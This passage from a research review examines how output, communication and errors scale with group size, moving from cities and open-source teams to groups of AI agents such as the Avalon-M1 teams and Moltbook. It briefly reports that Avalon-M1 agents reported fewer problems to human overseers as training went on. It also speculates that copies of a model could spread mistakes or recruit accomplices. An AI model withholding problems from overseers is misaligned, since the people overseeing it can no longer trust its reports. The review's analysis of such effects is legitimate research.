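Crimes with more offenders per incident tended to grow faster with population. The correlation was 0.76 in both sources, with p-values just under 0.05. Yang and colleagues then fitted their curve to all 98 combinations of crime and year. It described the data better than separate power laws, with 100 fitted numbers instead of 196. With the same settings, it also matched the growth of patents when they used the average number of inventors per patent as the group size.

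The sample is small, with only seven types of crime, and those with more offenders don't always grow faster with population. Burglary involves more offenders than assault in both sources but grows more slowly. The fit also depends on a very high number of encounters per person, about 2.6 million, or 100 a day for 70 years.

The number of partners is another weak point, because robbery involves only 0.74 partners on average in the national data. With so few partners, an exponent of 1.38 would require contacts to grow at about N^0.5, far faster than phone contacts do. Under-reporting could explain the gap, since police often arrest or record only some of the offenders. If robberies actually involved three partners, contacts would need to grow only at N^0.13. The evidence therefore supports the prediction that activities with more participants gain more from size, but it doesn't establish how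 much more.

### Forces that slow growth

Limited attention is one of several things that can reduce the value of a contact as contacts multiply. If a person divides a fixed amount of time among all contacts, and the value of a contact is proportional to the time spent on it, then doubling the number of contacts halves the value of each. In that case w equals a, and growth is linear. In Portuguese phone calls, however, total time spent on the phone had an exponent of 1.11, almost the same as the exponent for contacts, so the average person talked for longer in larger cities.

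Coordination also takes effort away from other work. Suppose each contact uses 1 per cent of an agent's budget and makes the rest of its work 5 per cent more productive. With k contacts, its output relative to working alone is

(1 − 0.01k)(1 + 0.05k)

Output per agent peaks at 1.8 when each agent has 40 contacts, returns to 1 at 80 and falls to zero at 100. If every agent in the group communicates with every other, output per agent therefore rises until the group has 41 members and then declines.

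Duplication can slow growth even when coordination takes no time or effort. If 1,000 agents each pick one of 1,000 ideas at random, they try about 632 different ideas. With 10,000 agents, they try almost all 1,000, so ten times the agents cover only 1.6 times as many ideas. Communication reduces this duplication if agents tell each other what they are working on, but can increase it if they all adopt the same suggestion.

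Congestion occurs when many members need the same resource. Burgess notes that Bettencourt's model assumes infrastructure has enough spare capacity for surges in demand. In a star of agents, this assumption could easily fail at the hub. If the hub can read 200 messages an hour, the work that has to pass through it stops growing once the other agents send more than that.

### The dispute over open-source teams

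We can see which of these forces is stronger in open-source software, because projects keep a public record of who changed what and when. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, found that output grew faster than the number of developers in projects with 5 to a few hundred active developers. In a typical project, doubling the number of developers multiplied output by about 2.5, an exponent of 1.3.

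Scholtes and colleagues reported the opposite in 2016. In their study of 58 large projects, output per developer fell as teams grew. According to *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), their data covered more than 30,000 developers and 500,000 sets of changes, and they identified growing coordination overhead as one cause of the decline.

In their reply, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Maillart and Sornette attributed the disagreement to the choice of projects. The superlinear growth they found held only up to about 30 to 50 developers, and most of their projects were smaller than that. Scholtes and colleagues, however, had deliberately chosen projects with more than 50 contributors.

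Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this explanation by applying each team's method to the other team's projects. The results depended more on the method than on the projects. The method used by Sornette and colleagues gave superlinear growth for 55 of the 58 large projects, while the method used by Scholtes and colleagues gave sublinear growth for 130 of 159 projects from the earlier study.

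Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. Sornette and colleagues averaged only the slopes that were significantly different from zero, which removed many small slopes and raised the average. Scholtes and colleagues included the first days of each project, when a few developers often upload code they wrote earlier, which makes small teams look extremely productive. After Gut and Goldman corrected both problems, about 85 per cent of projects showed superlinear growth under one method and 37 per cent under the other, so much of the disagreement remained.

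The two methods also define a team differently. Sornette and colleagues counted the developers active in a five-day window and compared that number with output in the same five days. A deadline could make more people contribute and make each of them work harder, producing an exponent above 1 even if the developers didn't help each other. Scholtes and colleagues counted everyone who had contributed in the past 295 days, including people who had since stopped. Researchers studying agents face a similar choice about whom to count, since a group of 1,000 may have only 50 members working at any moment.

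Other studies that Gut and Goldman describe suggest that both sides may be partly right. Gote and colleagues found slight gains in output per developer in teams of fewer than 20 contributors, and losses in larger ones. Productivity was also lower where developers more often edited other people's code. Murić and colleagues studied only projects with fewer than 20 contributors and found superlinear growth that weakened beyond ten contributors. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* draws on such findings to argue that superlinear output can become linear or sublinear as a group grows. If so, no single exponent describes software teams, and it is more useful to know the size at which the gains stop.

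### Applying the models to AI agents

Agents don't have to travel, and they can message a distant agent as easily as a near one. In Bettencourt's equations, if the cost of reaching other people doesn't rise with the size of the city, the exponent falls to 1 rather than rising above 7/6. Large cities are denser in his model because travelling farther costs more, and without that cost residents would spread out and meet no more people than before. Agents have no land to spread across, so the prediction of 1 doesn't apply to them, and the model gives no reason to expect 7/6 either.

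The tree model is easier to apply to AI agents, because developers decide who can communicate with whom. If agents work in teams of fixed size and rarely contact other teams, the model predicts linear growth. If they all read one message board and every note is equally likely to reach any agent, φ is 0 and the predicted exponent is 2. Developers can estimate the value of a from message logs by plotting the average number of contacts against group size. They still need to measure the outcome, since the logs don't show how much harm or benefit each contact produces.

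Outcomes could not keep growing with the square of the number of agents, because each agent can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. Suppose this limit, its context window, is a million tokens, and the agent reserves half for its own work. If each exchange with another agent takes up 5,000 tokens, the agent has room for 100 exchanges. Exchanging messages faster would fill this space sooner but wouldn't enlarge it. Summarizing the exchanges would make room for more of them, but each would convey less.

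Yang and colleagues' model shows what such a limit would do. The table is for a case in which each agent has 100 exchanges per task, picks its partners at random and seldom finds a suitable one.

| Growth of the group | Different agents contacted by each | β if one partner is needed | β if two are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | about 10 to 63 | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 63 to 95 | 1.18 | 1.36 |
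| 1,000 to 10,000 | 95 to 99.5 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

In a test with 10 to 100 agents, outcomes would seem to grow much faster than the number of agents, but beyond 1,000 agents the growth would be almost linear. In the model, adding an agent also matters most when the group is small relative to the number of exchanges each agent can have.

The model's main assumption, that partners are hard to find, holds less well for AI agents because an agent that needs a tester or a translator can often start a copy of itself with suitable instructions. If any copy can fill any role, the model predicts that an activity needing three partners becomes possible once a group has four agents, and then grows linearly with the size of the group. Searching for partners still matters when the activity requires something that copies lack, such as access to a particular computer or the abilities of a different AI model.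 Larger groups should have an advantage in these activities, and the advantage should increase with the number of partners needed.

Agents built on the same model also share its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, so they are likely to have similar ideas, especially if they have read the same documents. A message from the hundredth copy may add little to what the first ten suggested, so each contact could quickly become less useful for discovery as the group grows.

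The same similarity does not necessarily make a contact less effective at spreading a mistake or recruiting an accomplice. An argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade others, and copies that share a blind spot are less likely to correct each other. If contacts per agent grow as N^0.3 and the value of each contact for discovery falls as N^(−0.4), total discoveries grow as N^0.9. If the chance that a contact passes on a mistake stays constant, and mistakes grow in proportion to contacts, total mistakes grow as N^1.3. Discoveries per agent would then fall as the population grows while mistakes per agent rise, even though both depend on the same contacts. Bettencourt's model would give both the same exponent.

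An experimenter could test whether contact is responsible by growing the group while holding the number of contacts per agent, k, fixed. If output per agent rises when k can increase but stays level when k is fixed, the extra contacts are the likely cause. If it rises in both cases, the larger group must be raising output per agent in some other way, for example by letting each agent choose better partners.

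## What growth rates have been measured in groups of AI agents?

Zarov and colleagues applied the urban method to AI agents most directly, in teams of at most nine members. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has had more than 100,000 active accounts, but nobody controlled who joined or what they did.

### The Avalon-M1 teams

Zarov and colleagues trained a model, Avalon-M1-Mini, to work in teams. A lead agent reads the task, plans the work and can bring in up to eight specialists, giving each a role such as data engineer or reviewer. All the agents use the same weights, so they differ only in their instructions and what they have read since. They share files, an archive for longer documents and a message board with public channels. They can also send direct messages, tag each other, react to posts with emoji and read the full record of a teammate's work.

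The researchers reinforced every member's actions according to the total the team had earned by a deadline, without estimating each member's contribution. The deadline gave members a reason to work in parallel. During training, it increased from two hours to just over five.

For each task, the training software set a random limit on the number of specialists and penalised teams that hired fewer than the limit. Comparisons of cities have no such randomisation. But the exponents relate each outcome to the number of specialists the lead actually hired, and the lead may hire more for harder tasks. Zarov and colleagues therefore present the exponents as descriptions, not as the effect of adding an agent.

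### Code, messages and reading

The table shows their results for 35 types of long task. N is the number of specialists, from one to eight. A turn is one round of reasoning and action by one agent. The last column is calculated from the exponent.

| Quantity | β | 95% interval | Eight specialists compared with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 0.41 | 0.37–0.44 | 2.3 times |
| Text in direct messages | 0.78 | 0.74–0.82 | 5 times |
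| Turns taken | 0.80 | 0.78–0.82 | 5.3 times |
| Text written to the archive | 0.95 | 0.90–0.99 | 7 times |
| Pairs using direct messages | 1.02 | 1.01–1.04 | 8 times |
| Archive reads | 1.13 | 1.12–1.15 | 10 times |
| Text in public channels | 1.55 | 1.49–1.61 | 25 times |
| Reads of a teammate's record | 1.87 | 1.78–1.98 | 49 times |
| Tags of teammates | 2.50 | 2.42–2.61 | 180 times |
| Emoji reactions | 2.62 | 2.55–2.68 | 230 times |

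The largest teams took about five times as many turns as the smallest but wrote 2.3 times as much code, so they wrote less than half as many lines per turn.

Direct messages followed a star pattern, in which each specialist exchanges messages only with the lead. The number of pairs exchanging messages then equals the number of specialists, so the exponent is 1. If every member messaged every other, the number of pairs would rise from 1 to 36, an exponent of about 1.7. Each pair also wrote about 40 per cent less in the largest teams than in the smallest.

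Public communication grew faster. The amount of text agents wrote to the archive was nearly proportional to the number of specialists, but reads rose more steeply, probably because a document has more potential readers in a larger team.

Tags and reactions grew with exponents above 2, but they may not have grown faster than the number of pairs. The number of pairs grows with an exponent near 2 in large groups, but with an exponent of 2.4 from two to eight specialists, so tags per pair may have hardly changed.

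Zarov and colleagues suspected that code grew slowly because many tasks had a fixed target, such as rewriting a software library to match a specification. They separated tasks with a fixed specification or single answer from open-ended tasks that many strategies could solve. The exponent for lines of code was 0.31 in the fixed-target tasks and 0.66 in the open-ended ones. With eight specialists instead of one, teams wrote 1.9 times as much code in the fixed-target tasks and 3.9 times as much in the open-ended ones. The exponents for communication were nearly the same in both groups, so communication doesn't seem to explain the gap.

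The number of lines of code a team writes doesn't measure how useful the code is. A larger team may write the same function twice, and a one-line correction can be more useful than a thousand new lines. On ProgramBench, which tests rebuilding programs from scratch, Avalon-M1-Mini scored 30.6 per cent working alone and 31.2 per cent in its largest teams, so any extra code those teams wrote did little to make the programs work.

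### Counting the lead

All these exponents leave out the lead. Suppose that every member of a team, including the lead, writes 1,000 lines. A team with one specialist writes 2,000 lines and a team with eight writes 9,000. Output has risen 4.5-fold while the number of specialists has risen eightfold, so the exponent between these two points is

log 4.5 / log 8 ≈ 0.72

Zarov and colleagues report a figure of about 0.73, which comes from a fit to all eight sizes. Dividing the published exponents by 0.72 therefore roughly estimates growth with the size of the whole team. Lines of code would have an exponent of about 0.6 overall, 0.4 in fixed tasks and 0.9 in open-ended ones. Code output would still be clearly sublinear in fixed tasks but could be close to linear in open-ended ones.

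Counting the lead as a member also raises the exponents for communication. The exponent for archive reads rises from 1.13 to about 1.6, so it is no longer close to the exponents for wages and other economic output in cities, a resemblance Zarov and colleagues point out for the 1.13 figure. The comparison was weak anyway, since reading a document is an activity and wages are a result. Even the star pattern of direct messages becomes superlinear, with an exponent of about 1.4, because a team of two has one link and a team of nine has eight.

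Their other caveat is the narrow range of sizes. City populations vary by a factor of a thousand or more, but these teams vary only by a factor of eight, which is too little to show whether output levels off in larger teams. The exponent of 0.41 therefore summarizes fairly well how the amount of code grew from one specialist to eight, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much a hundred would write.

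### Time spent on coordination

Zarov and colleagues also modelled the cost of communication. Suppose that each link takes a fraction h of the working time of both agents it connects. In a team of n members, counting the lead, where everyone communicates with everyone else, each member has n − 1 links and spends this share of its time on coordination:

h(n − 1)

A tree has only n − 1 links in total. Each takes time from two agents, so the average share is

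2h(n − 1)/n

As the team grows, the share levels off just below 2h in a tree but keeps rising in a fully connected team until no time remains for the task.

To test the model, the researchers measured the share of working time that agents spent on coordination (actions directed at teammates or the shared archive) in 12,852 runs of long software and betting tasks. This share was 12 per cent with a limit of one specialist, 27 per cent with four and 30 per cent with eight. The tree formula fitted well, with h at about 0.16. The fully connected formula fitted worse than assuming the same share at every size. The fitted tree formula predicts that coordination takes 32 per cent of working time in a team of 100. The fitted fully connected formula predicts that it takes all working time at about 22 members.

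The teams weren't necessarily trees, even though the tree formula fit well. At every team size, specialists spent only 1 to 3 per cent of their time communicating with the lead. By the end of training, they spent about 6 per cent communicating with each other in teams limited to two specialists, and 12 per cent in teams limited to between five and eight. If each specialist kept gaining one contact for every three new teammates, a member of a 100-agent team would have more than 30 contacts, and coordination would probably grow faster than the tree formula predicts. The comparison between the formulas also counts all use of the archive as coordination. Excluding archive use lowers the average coordination share from 21 to 12.5 per cent and reduces the tree formula's advantage.

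Large teams earned the most when they spent 15 to 20 per cent of their time on coordination, and did worse than average when they spent almost none or more than 40 per cent. These differences were small, and harder tasks may both require more coordination and pay less.

A further formula shows why extra agents bring diminishing returns. If a fraction p of the work can be divided, a team's completion time relative to a lone agent's is

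(1 − p) + p/(nfu) + d

where f is the share of time left after coordination, u is the share of the divided work that proves useful, and d is any extra delay. Take a team of nine that spends 30 per cent of its time on coordination, so that f is 0.7. If p is 0.9, u is 0.8 and d is 0.05, the team finishes in about a third of the time that one agent would need. With these values of p and d, no number of agents could be more than 6.7 times as fast as one.

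### One agent with the same tokens

Larger teams also use more computation. When Zarov and colleagues gave a single agent as many output tokens as a full team, it recovered most of the team's advantage, but the share it recovered varied widely between benchmarks, as the table shows for four of them. The separate agents worked without communicating, and another copy of the model then chose one of their eight answers.

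| Benchmark | One agent | One agent, team's tokens | Eight separate agents | Team with up to eight specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 37.0% |
| Finding facts by search (BrowseComp) | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 28.0% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% | 23.5% |

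On the proofs, extra tokens account for the whole gain. On the professional tasks, where agents could divide the work and combine the results, the team beat both alternatives. Separate agents did best at searching, because at least one of the eight attempts often succeeded and the selector could recognise it. The software test had only 51 tasks, so the six-point gap between the team and the agent with the same number of tokens is a difference of three tasks.

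About 90 per cent of the training tokens came from team runs, and the researchers didn't train a comparable model to work only on its own, so the lone agent may be weaker than it could have been. Team training also seems to matter, since two other models scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks when working as teams than when working alone in the same software. The exponents come from one model trained for teamwork and might differ for other agents.

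### Links on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit where agents post in topic communities and comment and vote on posts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains that an agent that joins fetches a list of instructions from the site every 30 minutes and follows them, checking the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post.

Several researchers have mapped who replies to whom, linking agent A to agent B if A has replied to B at least once. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers Moltbook's first three and a half days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) uses the posts accessible on 2 February, and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 days of data.

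| Source | Period | Agents | Links | Links per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | first 3.5 days | 5,981 | 70,145 | 11.7 |
| Hou and Ji | to 2 February | 17,417 | 161,320 | 9.3 |
| Price and colleagues | first 12 days | 14,067 | about 109,000 | 7.8 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | first 40 days | about 121,000 | 1,151,825 | 9.5 |

The network in the last row has 20 times as many agents as the one in the first row but only 16 times as many links, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.93. Moltbook shows no increase in density like the one in the networks that Leskovec and colleagues followed, even though links accumulate over time, which should give the longest period the most links per agent. The comparison is rough because the methods differ. For example, Price and colleagues counted only direct comments on posts, up to 100 per post.

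Hou and Ji found that Moltbook had about as many links as human social networks of the same size. They infer that its interactions grow with size at a similar rate, but a single snapshot can't establish a growth rate.

Daily counts give a better estimate. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists the number of active agents and links for each of 11 days. A line fitted to all 11 days on logarithmic axes has a slope of about 1.1, which would mean that links grow slightly faster than agents. Without the first two days, when only 19 and 205 agents were active, the slope is about 0.8. The busiest days may have brought in many accounts that commented once and left, which would lower the number of links per agent. In the data of Price and colleagues, 46 per cent of accounts posted or commented only once.

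How much the agents interacted depended on more than their number. On 2 February, 19,753 agents made about 164,000 comments and replies, or 8 each. On 5 February, 12,373 agents made about 438,000, or 35 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute a surge of comments between 4 and 6 February to a change in the site's instructions. Anyone fitting the number of comments against the number of agents would treat some of that surge as an effect of the number of agents.

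### Attention and exchange

A few accounts receive much of the attention on Moltbook. Hou and Ji found that the top 10 per cent of agents received nearly half of all incoming links. In *MoltGraph*, which covers 11,874 agents over 30 days, the top 1 per cent accounted for 29 per cent of engagement and 46 per cent of betweenness, a measure of how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others. Votes were even more unequal in Price and colleagues' sample, where 1 per cent of accounts received 97 per cent of upvotes. The average number of links per agent is therefore a poor guide to how many a typical agent has.

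Few agents replied to those who had replied to them. In Holtz's network, agents returned 19.7 per cent of links. The degree, k, is about 21 if a reply in one direction counts as contact, but only 2.3 if agents must have replied to each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents returned 3.3 per cent of links, compared with 22 per cent on Twitter. For their network, k is about 19 by the looser definition and 0.3 by the stricter one. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since their data lack some replies deep within discussions.

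Conversations were also shallow. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that in 85.6 per cent of discussions no comment received a reply, and 91.4 per cent of authors never commented under their own posts. Longer discussions had more structure. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) that only 13 per cent of discussions with at least 25 comments consisted entirely of direct replies to the post, although discussions mostly became wider rather than deeper as they grew.

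Contact between agents on Moltbook also seems to have had little influence on what they posted. Li and colleagues compared agents' posts before and after they interacted with others, and found that the posts did not become more similar. In the formula Y = gNk, many links add little to an outcome if g, the amount each contact contributes, is close to zero. The Moltbook result suggests that the number of messages can be a poor measure of influence, though agents that share a task and a reward have more reason to use what they read.

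### Votes and the size of a discussion

De Marzo and colleagues followed Moltbook until October 2026 and report that the upvotes on a post grow with the number of comments beneath it, with an exponent of about 0.79. A post with twice as many comments has, on average, 1.73 times as many upvotes. On Reddit, the exponent is about 1. These exponents don't measure growth with the number of agents or users.

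If Moltbook had twice as many agents, the change in total upvotes would depend on how the new agents spread over discussions, which the exponent of 0.79 doesn't show. Upvotes would double if the agents started twice as many discussions of the same sizes as before, but would rise 1.73-fold if they wrote twice as many comments in the same number of discussions.

Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that votes and comments are weakly connected because the instructions agents carried out every 30 minutes included commenting but not upvoting. That could explain why votes are scarce, but a general reluctance to vote would lower them by the same proportion in every discussion and leave the exponent at 1. Some other influence must grow stronger with the size of the discussion. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether downvotes, the age of a post, the standing of its author or contentious content explained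 the pattern. None did, and the exponent stayed between 0.76 and 0.87 in every subset.

### How many accounts were autonomous agents?

Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but De Marzo and colleagues found only about 185,000 that had ever posted or commented. They cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which reported that about 17,000 people controlled the registered accounts, an average of 88 each. The site could not check whether an agent, a simple script or a person ran an account.

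Some accounts behaved like scripts. Among the 100 most active accounts that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, a quarter of the intervals between actions were shorter than a second, too short for a language model to read a post and compose a reply. Holtz found that 34 per cent of early messages were exact copies of others. De Marzo and colleagues excluded posts flooded with spam. These made up 0.8 per cent of posts but held about half of all stored comments, so including them could roughly double an estimate of comments per agent.

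These problems affect the number of agents, N, as well as the outcomes. If one person runs 88 copies with the same instructions, the number of accounts greatly overstates the number of independent participants. The number of weekly active agents also fell after launch, from a peak of about 124,000 to less than a tenth of that. Agents that stayed may have differed from those that left, so comparing busy and quiet months would not isolate the effect of population size.

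### Where growth was superlinear

Superlinear growth has so far appeared mainly in communication. In Avalon-M1's teams, agents read and posted more per specialist as the teams grew. Their code output grew sublinearly by the published measure, and at most close to linearly after a correction for the lead. On Moltbook, links grew faster than the number of agents only if the first two days are included. Neither source measured how any harm grows with the number of agents. Zarov and colleagues found that agents in some scenarios reported fewer problems to human overseers as training went on, but this was a change over training, not with team size.

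The growth in communication can't continue indefinitely. At an exponent of 1.55, a team with 100 specialists would produce about 1,260 times as much text in its public channels as a team with one. The measure of coordination time would leave out most of this burden, because it includes the tokens that agents write and the time their tools take, but not the tokens they read. Avalon-M1-Mini's context window holds about 131,000 tokens, so agents might have to ignore most of what their teammates wrote long before a team reached 100 specialists.

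## Do larger teams of agents discover and build more per agent?

The Avalon-M1 teams wrote less code per specialist as they grew, but they had at most nine members. Other experiments have counted solved tasks, software flaws and completed proofs, and some used a thousand agents or more.

A larger team can finish a job sooner, produce more per token, or reach a result that a single agent wouldn't reach however long it worked. Any of these gains can come without the others. If ten agents write a program in a tenth of the time one agent needs, using the same total number of tokens, the team has gained only speed. If every agent has the same token budget, an exponent β above 1 means that larger teams produce more per token. A very large team can be fast, and can even prove a previously unproved theorem, while each agent contributes less than it would in a small team.

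### Six tasks with equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the simplest, agents work without contact and an aggregator joins their answers. In a coordinated team, an orchestrator agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a debating team, every agent exchanges messages with every other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between members. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in teams of up to four agents, with the same tools and prompts throughout and about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

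The table shows average success rates for the single agent, and how far two kinds of team rose above or fell below them.

| Task | Single agent | Separate agents | Coordinated team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
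| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3 per cent. Financial analysis gained because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effect on operations. Agents working without coordinating achieved about 70 per cent of that gain.

The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. In three turns, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved six blocks into place and crafted it. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used tokens that the team needed for reasoning.

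The table's figures for separate agents are probably a weak baseline, because the aggregator only put the agents' answers together. It didn't compare them or take the kind of vote that beat debate in the experiments by Choi and colleagues.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents helped less where a single agent already did well, with a break-even point at a success rate of about 45 per cent. This rule matched 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task in software repairs and command-line work. It fits other results less well. On office tasks, for example, debating teams did 6 per cent better than a single agent, which already had a success rate of 63 per cent. The study's 260 combinations of model, team and task covered only six tasks, and when the researchers allowed for this, they could no longer confirm that the benefit of extra agents depends on how well a single agent does.

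The number of agents by itself had no significant effect on success. In a further test with one to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer agents when the teams debated, and it gained little from adding agents beyond five when an orchestrator led the team.

### Turns and errors

What did grow faster than the number of agents was the number of turns, or rounds of reasoning and response. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve

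turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents and the 95 per cent interval for the exponent is 1.69 to 1.76. Because the exponent applies to n + 0.5, it overstates growth with n itself in small teams. Between one agent and four, the curve rises from about 5.5 turns to 36, which corresponds to a β of about 1.4.

The curve also mixes the effect of the number of agents with the effect of their topology. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, three separate agents took 11.4 (β = 0.42), and three debating agents took 26.1 (β = 1.17). Both teams had three members, so the difference between them must come from how they worked together. Because a single curve is fitted to the averages for all kinds of team, much of that difference is counted as an effect of size.

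With a fixed token budget, more turns leave fewer tokens for each turn. The single agent could use about 670 reasoning tokens per turn, while the hybrid team, which took 44.3 turns, could use about 110. Kim and colleagues conclude that each agent can do too little reasoning when a team has more than three or four agents. That conclusion applies to small fixed budgets. In the largest runs by OpenAI and Anthropic, each agent wrote millions of tokens, and the companies increased the computation as they added agents.

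The matched budget of 4,800 tokens probably also excludes much of what agents wrote to each other. The single agent and the hybrid team had almost the same success rates, at 46.6 and 45.2 per cent, but the single agent had five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. If both had used the same total number of tokens, their successes per token would also have been almost the same.

Kim and colleagues report error-amplification factors of 17.2 for separate agents, 7.8 for debating teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for coordinated teams, with the single agent set at 1. These factors measure how much extra work coordination failures caused, estimated from the tokens in records of the agents' work, so they don't mean that separate agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The researchers put the ratio of failure rates at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates imply a ratio of 1.18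 for separate agents and 1.01 for coordinated teams.

Separate agents exchange no messages, so the factor of 17.2 can't describe mistakes spreading from one agent to another. Kim and colleagues attribute it to mistakes that reach the combined answer because no agent checks them. The researchers applied a single factor for each kind of team to all six tasks. The factors support having someone check the work, but they don't show whether errors per agent rise or fall as a team grows.

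### A logistic curve for a thousand agents

An earlier study found more encouraging results for larger teams. In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian and colleagues (2024) ran networks of more than a thousand agents and found that as agents were added, the quality of their work followed a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and then levelling off.

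In these networks, an agent called an actor sits at each node and produces a version of the work, such as a program. A critic on each link tells the next actor what to improve. Only the latest version moves on, without the conversation that led to it. The amount of text that the last agent must read therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of actors. In a fully connected network, it would otherwise grow with the square of that number. Networks with irregular links scored better on average than chains, trees or fully connected networks.

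Such a network can have a thousand agents but far fewer actors producing work, because critics count as agents too. A fully connected network of 45 actors has 990 links, each with its own critic, for a total of 1,035 agents. Each link also requires at least two rounds of conversation, so computation grows with the number of links.

A logistic curve for quality also differs from a power law for output because the whole network produces one answer or program, whose score can't exceed 1. If the score doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 as a network grew from one agent to 1,000, that would be a large improvement in quality, but the exponent β would be only 0.1. The improvement may still be worth the expense to a developer who needs one very good program.

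The experiments used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and later work has not always found the same curve. Kim and colleagues cite research that found no significant universal pattern. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) calls the evidence on scale mixed and notes that further calls to a model can improve or worsen results.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested one to eight copies of the same model in a plain group discussion. Over three rounds, each agent read everything the others had written, and then the first agent gave the final answer. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy often rose to a peak and then fell as agents were added. Models a tenth of that size generally did worse in a group than alone. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents.

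Longer discussions also give each agent more to read, which could itself cause mistakes. To rule this out, the researchers padded the shorter discussions with neutral text until all were the same length. One model's score in abstract algebra still rose and then fell, from 60.8 per cent with two agents to 72.5 per cent with four and 64.7 per cent with eight. But the researchers asked 17 questions three times each, so these scores are 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51. Such small differences could easily be chance, although similar patterns in other subjects and in a structured debate make the result more credible.

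This is compatible with the logistic curve. Agents that receive only the latest version of a program avoid much of the reading that burdened the discussion groups, and neither Kim and colleagues nor the discussion experiments used more than nine agents. Together, the results suggest that the best team size depends on what agents pass to each other.

### Searching for software flaws

Tasks that agents can easily divide should suit large groups best. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The 45 agents had the same instructions, and each had its own virtual machine. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and could look wherever they liked. Another agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran separate agents and assigned each a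 section of the projects' core code.

The table gives results for Claude Mythos Preview. The figure of 133 is half of 266, because roughly half of the flaws the coordinating agents found were outside the core code.

| Search | Flaws | Tokens | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents, core code | 21 | 6.5 million | about 310,000 |
| Coordinating agents, all code | 266 | 27 million | about 100,000 |
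| Coordinating agents, core flaws only | about 133 | 27 million | about 200,000 |

The coordinating agents found nearly 13 times as many flaws but used four times as many tokens, so they found about three times as many flaws per token. Counting only flaws in the core code, they found about 1.5 times as many per token, which Anthropic describes as comparable. One of the searches found only 21 flaws, so a 1.5-fold difference could be due to chance.

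Much of the coordinating agents' advantage therefore seems to have come from where they looked. Code outside the core directories may contain flaws that are easier to find, and the separate agents had no instructions to look there. But the last row of the table may slightly understate the coordinating agents' efficiency, because it includes the tokens they used outside the core code. If they used half their tokens there, they needed about 100,000 tokens for each core flaw.

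The experiment can't show how much of this was due to communication, because the coordinating agents both had a forum and could choose where to search. Separate agents with the same freedom might have done as well, or might all have searched the same promising files. The experiment also doesn't give an exponent, since Anthropic reports only one size of coordinating group. With the same arrangement, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, so the model may matter at least as much as coordination. However, the two runs may have used different numbers of tokens.

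Only 12 flaws appeared in both searches. The coordinating agents had therefore missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. This suggests that many flaws remained. A method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping gives a rough total for the core code:

133 × 21 / 12 ≈ 230

The estimate assumes the two searches were independent. But both used the same model and probably found the same easy flaws, so the true total is likely higher.

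With many flaws still undiscovered, agents don't yet compete for the same ones. This fits the coordinating agents' steady rate of about ten flaws per million tokens. Growth should become sublinear once a group is large enough to run out of flaws to find. The small overlap is also a reason to run both kinds of search, but a weak one if the aim is to find as many flaws as possible. The separate agents added nine new flaws for 6.5 million tokens, while the coordinating agents would have found about 64 more with that budget if their rate had held. Adding separate agents is more useful when missing even one flaw would be serious.

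### Working on the same program

An agent that overlooks a flaw doesn't spoil another agent's search, but agents working on a shared program can break each other's changes. Anthropic tested this by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents proposed changes, called pull requests, which the group had to merge into the main version. Anthropic tried five models and three sets of instructions, one of which made a single agent chief executive. The choice of instructions made little difference.

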